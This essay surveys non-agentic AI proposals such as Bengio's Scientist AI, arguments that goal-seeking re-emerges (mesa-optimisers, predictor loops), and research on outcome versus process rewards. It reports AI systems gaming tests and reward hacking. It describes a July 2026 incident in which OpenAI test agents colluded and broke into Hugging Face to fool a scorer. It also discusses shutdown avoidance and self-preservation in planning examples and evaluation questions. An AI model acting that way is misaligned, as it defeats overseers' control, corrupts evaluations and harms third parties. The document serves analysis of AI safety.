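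Readable goals can still be bad. In the earlier two-step example, preparing was worth 2.16 with the off switch working and 2.7 with it disabled. A scaffold that asks the Predictor to value each plan and carries out the best one would disable the switch, even though every prediction was honest. The guardrail would prevent this only if its designers had counted losing the ability to switch the system off as a harm. Their definition of harm has to anticipate what a capable planner might find. Bengio and colleagues say that writing a definition strong enough to withstand such pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rough one can be enough for a guardrail, since nothing trains the Predictor to find its gaps. But a scaffold that searches for the best plan can find those gaps.

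The 2025 proposal described how a user might turn Scientist AI into an agent. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out each answer, and feed in the results. To prevent this, the proposal suggested using Scientist AI to judge whether each question or answer was too dangerous, together with laws and international treaties. The 2026 theorem covers the Predictor but not agents that people build around it.

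### Matching the strongest models

Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI need not contain less knowledge than an ordinary language model. Contextualisation adds information about sources without removing any, so a good enough Predictor could also predict the next word of any text. The same network designs and amount of computing power could then produce comparable knowledge. They call the claim an engineering requirement that their paper does not test.

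In 2025 Bengio and colleagues hoped that Scientist AI would outperform other approaches, not just match them. The rules of Go fit on about a page, but playing well takes a large network. Programs given the rules can generate as many practice games as they need, which is how they overtook programs that imitated human players. If a world model captured the rules behind scientific data, it could likewise generate training examples for the inference machine, limited only by computing power. But Go's rules are given in advance, while a world model has to discover its own. Bengio and colleagues compared the search for good theories to someone with poor eyesight looking for the world's mountains with only an altimeter, since the system learns how good a theory is only by trying it. They proposed starting from theories that scientists already have. At the time, researchers had tried these training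 methods only on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading language models.

The Predictor in the full design would not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing model into a guard for AI agents, which is cheaper and quicker but, they said, offers weaker assurances.

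The guard must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find plans whose dangers the guard can't detect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, object that it is unclear why anyone would then use the untrusted agent, since the guard would have similar abilities at a similar cost. Bengio's group replies in effect that companies will build agents anyway, and that somebody should be able to check them. This is a good reason to build a guard now, while agents are already in use, but it doesn't explain why a developer with a fully capable Scientist AI would still want the agent. By then the agent's main advantages would probably be speed and convenience, which matter to a developer with competitors.

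### LawZero's progress by late 2026

LawZero started with US$30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. Its initial backers included the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

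Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Gates Foundation was also supporting LawZero, whose board included the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Bengio said he had felt desperate about the risks three years earlier but was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still pursuing agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

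*Safety from Honesty* reports no trained Predictor and no experiments, and leaves testing of contextualisation and the Predictor's caution to future work. In September 2026, Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Bengio still wrote of Scientist AI's "design requirements" in *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later*. Their article responds to that summer's break-ins by AI agents and makes the Predictor one of several safeguards. This is a more modest aim than relying on the safety bound alone, and it suits a component that still needs testing. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch closes the security hole, interrupts an essential service or opens another hole. Code would compare those estimates with fixed limits, and separate checks would confirm that the agent had permission and the right target.

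A case involving a different forecasting guard, SafePred, suggests why those separate checks matter. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. Before filing a dispute, the agent asked for a forecast and received a risk score of zero. It took this to mean that it had met all the conditions for filing, and went ahead with its original plan. In LawZero's design, code rather than the agent would apply the forecast, which should prevent an agent from misreading it this way. But programmers could build the same mistake into the code by treating a low estimate of harm as proof that an action was authorised.

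In a late 2026 CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio also called for companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable AI systems. A pause would help his own project, because each stronger agent raises the standard a guard has to meet.

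## Whether goal-seeking returns without being trained for

Scientist AI, like most non-agentic proposals, depends on the claim that a system won't pursue goals unless it is designed or trained to. Critics have given four reasons to doubt this. The best plan for almost any task may be one that gives the AI more control. Training on hard tasks may produce a planner inside the network. A model trained on human writing may pick up human drives. And anyone with a good predictor can write a short program that runs it as an agent.

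These arguments are not equally serious. The idea itself fails if goal-seeking returns even when everyone uses a design as its inventors intended, but if it returns only because somebody adds something, the idea may be sound even though others can make the system goal-seeking.

### Plans that put the AI in charge

In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagined a person asking a tool AI for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the money, energy and influence available. The AI is also one of the person's resources, and an unusually capable one. Armstrong argued that for almost any goal, the best plan is therefore to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

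Suppose a charity asks how to supply medicine to as many clinics as possible, and the tool scores three plans:

| Plan | Clinics supplied | Who runs the deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Hire three more drivers | 40 | Staff |
| Ask the tool for a new schedule every morning | 55 | Staff, on the tool's advice |
| Let the tool hire drivers and spend the money | 80 | The tool |

The tool ranks the last plan highest because it supplies the most clinics. The tool gives no credit for running a charity, and every number in the table may be accurate. Armstrong added that the plan might be less obvious than this. It could be a complicated scheme that creates an agent as a side effect, or it could resemble the middle row, where people come to follow the tool's advice every day and so indirectly make it an agent.

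One reader objected that a tool instructed to suggest a plan and stop would simply stop. Armstrong replied that stopping ends the tool's own calculation but doesn't limit what the plan does. The reader then pointed out that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu. But Google Maps searches only among roads, and a tool that searches among plans of every kind has far more to choose from. Its operators could exclude plans that increase its influence, but they would need a definition of influence that covers those plans without ruling out all useful advice. Armstrong granted that a tool limited to low-impact plans would have a low impact, but thought this didn't help much while nobody knew how to specify the limit.

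Armstrong also said the real question was how far such a toy case applies to real systems. His argument assumes a system that searches among plans and ranks them by their results. It therefore refutes the claim that Karnofsky's tool is safe merely because it displays its plans. Even a careful developer with no rivals would receive plans like the one in the last row, and would be safe only as long as someone recognised them.

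Other designs avoid this problem, at least in part. Few overseers would give a high rating to a plan that hands over the budget, so an approval-directed agent or one trained with MONA would propose such a plan only if the overseer missed what it did. An accurate imitator would propose one no more often than the person it copies. A predictor that only estimates the results of plans people have written doesn't rank anything, but it also can't find plans its users hadn't thought of, which was much of the appeal of a planning tool.

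### Planners that nobody designed

The second argument is that training could produce a network that is itself an optimiser. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most neural networks are like the bottle cap, and may just apply rules of thumb that gradient descent found. But gradient descent could also produce a network that runs its own search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser. Its objective might agree with the training score in familiar situations and differ from it elsewhere.

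The paper gives a simple model of when training would favour this. It measures searching in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain. Training has P bits to spend on tasks of N different kinds, each of which needs its own solution. Building an inner search that contributes x bits to every task costs f(x) of the P bits, and training spreads whatever is left over the N kinds of task. The best choice of x is

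$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right)$$

Say that P is 1,000 and an inner search of strength x costs 10x² bits to build:

| Kinds of task | Best strength of inner search | Bits per task with it | Bits per task without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training does best by relying almost entirely on ready-made rules when there are 20 kinds of task, and entirely on an inner search when there are 200. The model makes many questionable assumptions, as they acknowledge. They thought that a preference for simple networks, a need to model people and an ability to store information would also favor inner search, while a limit on computing time would discourage it. They also suggested that developers could lower the risk by building many narrow services, as in Drexler's model.

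Few tasks are as varied as predicting the text of the internet, most of which people wrote. The 2019 paper's reasoning therefore applies to base language models too, although the paper was mainly about RL. It expressed certainty that the systems of the time contained no dangerous planners, but left open whether later ones would.

Researchers have since found modest planning in language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies a strict test, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write earlier text that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" before "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded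 consistently.

Hanna and Ameisen then altered the models' internal calculations. When they switched off the features that represented the coming word, models that had correctly chosen "an" did worse. When they made those features five times as strong in cases where models had failed, the models did much better, even those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. So the smaller models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

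The models' planning was limited. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often chose a rhyme early, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku did, choosing "rabbit" in advance and writing a line about hunger to lead up to it.

All the models in Hanna and Ameisen's main tests had some training after pretraining. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares a further-trained version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with its base model. On 13 tasks where the further-trained version planned its answer, it solved all 13 and the base model solved 7. The base model still planned in many of these cases, but sometimes went wrong because it also pursued a competing plan. The comparison is small and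 favours the further-trained version, because it uses only tasks where that version was known to plan. But it suggests that planning begins in pretraining and that later training refines it.

In all these cases the models were planning text. A network that writes "an" to make room for "accountant" is still making an accurate prediction. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) provides similar evidence from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that were trained to predict sequences from simple simulated systems. The next value became easier to read from their internal activity at deeper layers, as one would expect if each network were gradually improving an internal prediction model. If so, these networks contain an optimiser, but it optimises a forecast. Even that is uncertain, because Hanna and Ameisen warn that researchers can sometimes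 read information from a network that the network never uses.

A dangerous planner would also need a goal involving the world outside the text. Pretraining doesn't favor such a planner, because one that distorted its predictions to influence readers would score worse on text that is already written. It could survive training only by limiting the distortions to situations that training didn't cover. Experiments on grammar, rhymes and number sequences can't show whether such planners exist.

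The 2019 argument therefore rules out concluding that a deep-learning system has no goals just because its training objective has none. This applies to base models and to systems trained with MONA, however careful the developer is. The argument doesn't show that a predictor is likely to acquire a dangerous goal, and the evidence so far hasn't settled whether it is.

Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They also point out that the Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so an inner planner can't carry a plan from one to the next. This removes one of the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues thought favoured planners. But a planner could still coordinate without memory by working out what it would do when asked a different question and acting accordingly, like the myopic systems that reason about their own copies.

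### Drives that come with the text

A network that imitates people may also pick up goals without running any search. Bengio points out that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are themes throughout human writing. A model trained to continue that writing will reproduce them, even if it is never rewarded for surviving.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text with about 1 percent invented documents added, which showed AIs misbehaving in one case and behaving well in the other.

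The researchers then put 4,174 questions to the models. Each described a situation facing an AI and offered two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The bad option was always one that would help with a wide range of goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents dealt with the situations in one group of questions and left out those in the other:

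| What the model read | Bad option chosen, situations in the documents | Bad option chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Text with AI discussion removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Ordinary text and misbehaving AIs | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Ordinary text and well-behaved AIs | 9 percent | 6 percent |

No reward was involved, so the text the models read was enough to change their answers. The last column is the better test because the model couldn't rely on having read about the same situation. In that column, the stories about good AIs still cut the bad answers from 40 percent to 6 percent.

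But these figures are poor evidence of a drive. A model that guessed between two options would choose the bad one half the time, so 45 percent may reflect only a weak preference. The questions also ask what an AI assistant would do, so a model could answer by recalling how AIs behave in films, and it never has to carry out its choice. The filter doesn't isolate human drives either, since it removed writing about AI and left writing about people. The remaining 31 percent could come from human ambition or guesswork.

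The effect of the initial training text persisted after some further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on sample conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When also instructed to behave well, the model first trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model first trained on text about good AIs. The later training didn't reward the models for completing tasks, so the study doesn't show whether the effect would survive heavy RL.

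Other evidence suggests that post-training makes models behave less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares how closely models reproduce human behaviour in a large collection of psychology experiments. Base models in the Qwen family improved from one generation to the next, but their post-trained versions fell further behind them. The paper's explanation is that training for approval and for correct answers overwrites the habits and biases that models pick up in pretraining. One might expect this training to weaken dangerous drives if they came mainly from imitating people, and to strengthen them if they came mainly from reward. The experiments don't measure drives such as self-preservation, so they can't settle where those drives come from.

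A model that accurately imitates goal-seeking people will imitate their pursuit of goals too. A base model's output therefore can't be assumed harmless merely because pretraining doesn't reward effects on the world. This is a much weaker objection to the original proposal to imitate a chosen, trustworthy person, which accepted that person's motives from the start. Developers can also change the training text. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good stories lowered average scores on seven common ability tests by at most 4 percentage points, and that adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. Scientist AI's contextualisation is a more thorough remedy for the same problem, but it is still untested.

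### A loop around a predictor

Suppose that a predictor has no planner inside it and no human drives, and that all its answers are honest. Someone can still build an agent from it with a short program that holds a goal G and a record h of what has happened so far:

1. The program lists some possible next actions, or asks the predictor to suggest them.
2. For each action, it asks the predictor how likely G is if the program takes that action.
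3. It takes the action with the highest probability, adds the result to the record, and starts again.

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\ Q(G \mid h_t, a)$$

Asking one question about each of 20 possible actions at each of 50 steps takes 1,000 questions. A program that looks three actions ahead before every step compares 8,000 sequences each time, or 400,000 in all. That is a lot of questions, but the person asking them doesn't have to train anything.

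The predictor still has no preference about the outcome, but the program as a whole is fully a goal-seeker. Like the scaffold in the earlier example that would disable the off switch, it may protect itself simply because this makes success more likely.

When a program acts on a predictor's answers, its behavior depends on the question the predictor is given. If the question is what a particular careful person would do next, the program imitates that person, including their scruples. If the question is which action is most likely to achieve the goal, no one's scruples limit the choice. Bengio believes that developers can build a capable agent around an honest predictor without giving up its safety guarantees, though the 2026 theorem doesn't cover such agents.

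People began using predictors as agents almost as soon as they could. According to one forum commenter, somebody had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release to developers in June 2020. The first widely used programs that ran a predictor in a loop, such as AutoGPT in 2023, worked badly. A loop can't make up for a predictor that is poor at judging actions, and small mistakes build up over a long task. A predictor in a loop becomes a capable agent only as its forecasts improve.

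A reader of *Tools want to become agents* asked how anyone would stop people from gradually making a tool more like an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time. AI companies are also building agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

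This argument applies to any system that forecasts well, but it doesn't refute any of the designs. A developer who had no rivals and kept the predictor secure could leave the loop out. Otherwise, everyone else with access would have to leave it out too, and adding it is far cheaper than training a model. A non-agentic design can therefore be sound and still need controls on who uses it and how.

### The Hugging Face break-in

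Most of the striking examples of unwanted goal-seeking come from systems trained with RL. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of solving the problem, and OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *If Anyone Builds It* blames training methods that reward any cheating they fail to catch. This explanation counts against those methods but leaves open whether a system could become equally effective in some other way.

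In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer graded their work so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

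Bengio attributes such behaviour to how RL works. A system trained on rewards keeps acting after training as if rewards were still coming, and a larger system trained for longer is better at finding ways to get them. When several agents have overlapping goals, cooperating helps each of them, so on this account they can conspire without being trained to.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks to gather information for the others. This fits the account less well, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which could come from human writing, where people often make sacrifices for colleagues. But some of the agents that took the risk had little budget left for their own tasks, so they may have given up very little.

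The investigation didn't cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't show which stage was responsible for the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular RL runs reinforced the misbehaviour in cases like this one.

The incident is therefore evidence against agents trained by RL, but hardly any against systems that only predict. The agents had a task, a score and the tools to act, all of which a predictor lacks. A fair test would put the same network in the same setup before its RL training. Even that could mislead, because a base model would probably lack the skill to carry out a long attack, so its failure would not show that it lacked goals. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the models' choices instead of their achievements,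 but they learned little about what the models would actually do.

A predictor inside the loop could still have produced the same result. If the code's goal were a passing score, and breaking into another company's computers offered the best chance of one, honest forecasts would lead the program to break in.

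## What reinforcement learning on outcomes gained

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as a won game, a correct answer or a passed test. Training on such rewards encourages the kind of cheating that the Hugging Face agents attempted, but it has also produced many of the strongest AI systems. Developers of non-agentic systems have to do without this training, so the competitive case against those systems depends on how much it improves performance.

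### Branwen's argument

Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will displace tools because agents earn more and learn better.

The argument about earnings starts with the person who approves the tool's advice. Suppose human approval takes up half the time that a trading program needs for each decision. However fast the developers make everything else, the program can never trade more than twice as quickly as it does now. This is an instance of Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and the AI does the rest s times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

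$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

A person who takes up a tenth of the time at the start soon takes up most of it:

| Speed of the AI's part | Speed of the whole job | Share of the time the person takes |
|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 10 percent |
| 10 times faster | 5.3 times faster | 53 percent |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 times faster | 92 percent |

The better the tool becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person. Branwen's example is chess played by people with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players did best by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. By then the person was introducing errors and providing very little protection, which also weakens the argument that tools are safer.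 Branwen expected regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents, but not to remove the pressure to make it.

Branwen's argument about learning begins with a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions. He noted that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares ideal systems, so it doesn't show which kind developers can build more cheaply.

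His more practical point is that a system learns faster if it chooses what to try next. Suppose a laboratory wants to find, to the nearest milligram, the dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams at which a drug becomes toxic. If it fixes all its tests in advance, it needs about 1,000. If it tests 500 milligrams first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range, it needs 10. Some skills can't be learned without this kind of choice. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so even a huge record of its movements may contain no grip. A robot that repeats and varies its best attempts can gradually learn to grip.

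Branwen used "agency" broadly, applying it to networks that choose which parts of a text to focus on and to programs that pick their own training examples. Neither has to choose outputs for their effects on the world, so the developer of a non-agentic system could use both. The laboratory could also find its answer in 10 tests with a tool that only prints the next dose to try, much as Karnofsky had suggested. Branwen's argument is strongest for skills like gripping, where a system must try thousands of actions and nobody can approve each one.

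### Barak's reply

In 2023 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He compared a pretrained network to a forklift. He estimated that about 99.9 percent of the computation behind a chatbot like GPT-3.5 went into learning to predict text, and very little into later training. Pretraining involves trillions of small adjustments, and a system that had to act and wait for a reward before each one could never make so many. Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them, but he argued that most of their intelligence comes from a part that isn't an agent.

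The history of RL supports him. According to *The Second Half*, an essay written after the first reasoning models appeared, OpenAI originally hoped to turn games, websites and whole computers into training environments and solve them all with RL. It made great progress on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but an agent trained in one environment couldn't transfer its skill to another, and none came close to using a computer well. The agents lacked the general knowledge that a network picks up from predicting text.

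One of Barak's readers answered that companies can easily turn a good predictor into an agent and are under pressure to do so, which Barak didn't dispute. His reply therefore shows that a predictor alone should be compared to the same predictor with RL added, but it doesn't show that a predictor can compete without further training. If Barak is right, RL might add very little.

### Copying people and self-play in Go

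DeepMind made a comparison of this kind for the game of Go in 2017. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned only by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and estimates how good each move is and who will win. To choose a move, the program uses these estimates to guide a search through 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. After each game, training adjusts the network so that its move estimates come closer to the search's results and its predictions of the winner come closer to the actual result. Later searches then start from better estimates, and the cycle repeats.

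The team also trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts, and combined it with a search in the same way. The network correctly predicted 60.4 percent of the moves in a test set, a record at the time. This player was stronger than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but within 24 hours AlphaGo Zero was beating it. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

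A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. The team rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four:

| Program | How it learned | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games, then RL | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games, then RL | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games, then self-play like AlphaGo Zero's | 4,858 |
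| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play only | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without the search | Self-play only | 3,055 |

These results confirm that imitation limits performance, since the network that was better at predicting human moves was worse at winning. They are weaker evidence of how much performance a non-agentic design gives up, because both players in the direct comparison were goal-seeking and used search to pick moves that would win. They differed in that only one was first trained on human games. The last row of the table shows that without search, AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 points, far more than the 327 points separating it from AlphaGo Master. Even that smaller gap isn't purely the effect of starting from human games, because AlphaGo Master also used hand-designed features.

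Go is also unusually well suited to RL. Its rules provide a perfect simulator, every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games in a few days. Most paid work has no such simulator, and somebody has to decide what counts as success.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Unlike a Go-playing program, a language model that solves a problem in writing produces steps that a person can read, so developers can reward either the final answer or the steps. Process rewards are given to each step according to how good it looks. They are the closest thing in ordinary language-model training to Christiano's idea that an overseer should approve actions instead of results.

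Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of process- and outcome-based feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems, then counted wrong final answers and correct final answers reached through at least one faulty step, which human raters identified. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions per problem, and its final answer was either the most common one or one chosen with the help of a reward model.

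| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Copying written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 percent | 11.4 percent |
| RL on final answers | Reward model | 16.6 percent | 12.4 percent |
| Copying, then RL on scores from a model trained on outcomes | Reward model | 12.7 percent | 3.4 percent |
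| Copying, then RL on scores from a model trained on steps | Reward model | 12.9 percent | 3.8 percent |

Models rewarded for correct final answers got almost as many right as models trained to copy people, with far less human effort. The models in the first and third rows saw only five worked examples, while the others learned from about 7,000, but they reasoned badly more often, even when their answers were right. A correct answer with a false explanation may be worse for a pupil than no answer, and a developer looking for signs of deception needs the explanation to be sound.

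The last two rows surprised the researchers. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct agreed more closely with human ratings of individual steps than with its own training labels. Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be specific to the problems they used.

The last row also bears on myopia. For that system, the team treated each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest rating, and continued from there. It was then trained to write such steps directly. This is much like MONA, which came a little over two years later. The myopic system got 12.9 percent of answers wrong, against 12.7 percent for the system that learned from outcomes, so looking only one step ahead barely reduced accuracy here. But the problems were easy, the two results are too close to rank, and the network that judged the steps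 had started as a copy of the one trained on outcomes.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, strengthened the case for process rewards. The team collected human ratings of the steps in solutions to competition-level maths problems and trained a reward model on them. For each problem, a language model wrote 500 solutions and the reward model chose one. The version trained on steps chose better than versions trained on outcomes at every amount of data the team tried. It reached 78.2 percent accuracy on the test problems, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). Lightman and colleagues weren't sure what the fairest comparison was, because checking only final answers also rewards solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which may be unusually common in the test they used.

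The experiment tested how well the reward model judged finished work. Picking the best of 500 attempts optimizes only mildly against the reward model, similar to a quantilizer with q = 1/500. An RL algorithm repeatedly updates the model writing the attempts towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so it can find errors in the reward model that would rarely show up among 500 ordinary attempts. The 2023 result therefore left open whether a step-by-step reward model would remain reliable as a training signal.

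### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained with RL to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's charts showed scores on a maths competition rising with more RL and with more time to think, but did not include the amount of computation used. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed public account of such training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in January 2025.

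DeepSeek began with a base model and gave it no examples of human reasoning, on the theory that copying people would limit what it could discover. Training the first version, R1-Zero, repeated four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question in maths, programming or logic.
2. A program checks each final answer against the correct one, or runs the code on a set of tests. It also checks that the model has put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
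3. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group.
4. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

For the third step, DeepSeek computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all 16. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. Many developers therefore keep only questions that a model gets right between about 20 and 80 percent of the time, according to Nathan Lambert, in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture that covers models up to April 2026.

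R1-Zero solved 15.6 percent of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for schools, at the start of training and 77.9 percent at the end. Training took 10,400 steps, in which the model wrote more than 5 million answers. Without being shown how, it began to write longer chains of thought, check its own work and try other approaches. At one point it started using the word "wait" far more often as it went back over earlier steps.

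The jump from 15.6 to 77.9 percent is the most striking evidence for outcome rewards, but it overstates what a non-agentic developer would lose, because a base model with a bare prompt is a weak example of what prediction can do. Developers can also train a model to copy the written reasoning of a system that has already been through RL. DeepSeek improved several smaller models this way. Lambert gives the example of OpenThinker3-7B, which learned from a public set of 1.2 million examples and reached strong results with no RL of its own. Once RL has produced reasoning skill in one model, others can evidently learn it by imitation. But instead of imitating a trustworthy person, the smaller models are then imitating a system that learned to pursue rewards.

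### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards

DeepSeek also tried process rewards early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, lists the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning or to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a network to score the steps also leads to reward hacking, in which the model earns high reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Developers then have to keep retraining the scoring network, which is expensive. Only that expense is a competitive reason, since a developer with no rivals would face the other difficulties too.

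The finished R1 also had to write well and give helpful answers, which no program can check, so in the last stage of RL DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety, whose scores stand in for human approval. DeepSeek used them for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

Outcome rewards also allowed developers to relax another safeguard. In the earlier example, a penalty of strength β = 0.2 for straying from the base model kept any behaviour from becoming more than 148 times as likely. DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which raises the limit to e¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 435 digits and too large to constrain the model in practice. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty never tied the model to its starting point for long. Lambert reports that later projects in maths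 usually removed the penalty altogether, because it is hard to cheat a program that checks answers. Developers of agents have begun to bring it back, but to keep training stable.

Process rewards remain in use. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that they help models learn faster and work out which steps mattered, but that models still exploit the judge when it is the main source of reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes replacing the judge, where possible, with programs that check each step automatically. It also notes that when developers apply step scores to agents, they often cannot tell whether a single action was right, so they estimate its value from how the task turned out. This brings back the incentive that MONA was designed to remove, so process rewards used this way no longer serve as a prevention strategy.

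### From reasoning models to agents

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. Its developers expected to fix this in the next version, because training exercises that involve tools aren't hard to build. By Lambert's account, the industry moved quickly. In July 2025 the Chinese model GLM-4.5 combined reasoning with training for agent tasks. By December, DeepSeek's V3.2 was reasoning in the middle of using tools, and the company no longer kept its reasoning models separate. The releases of early 2026 were designed for long tasks with many rounds of tool use, and some for groups of agents working together.

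*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) lists some of what the leading systems had done by then. One project used AI to convert a program of about 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. In another, an AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, confirmed them and drafted fixes. As Branwen had predicted, a tool that left each small decision to a person could hardly have worked that fast. But these results came from whole systems and don't show how much was due to RL, better pretraining, or spending more money on each run.

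Commercial demand pushed in the same direction. Branwen had argued that people want to reach their destination rather than get advice on the best route. Software was a natural place to start because tests can check a program as an answer key checks a sum. *The Second Half*, however, argued that AI's exam results had so far changed the economy very little, partly because evaluations give the system a task and leave it alone, whereas a real customer talks to it throughout. If so, some of the most valuable work will keep a person involved anyway, and using a tool instead of an agent sacrifices less there.

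If only one company gave up outcome rewards, it would probably lose customers to its rivals, but a rule that applied to every developer would remove this disadvantage. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead.

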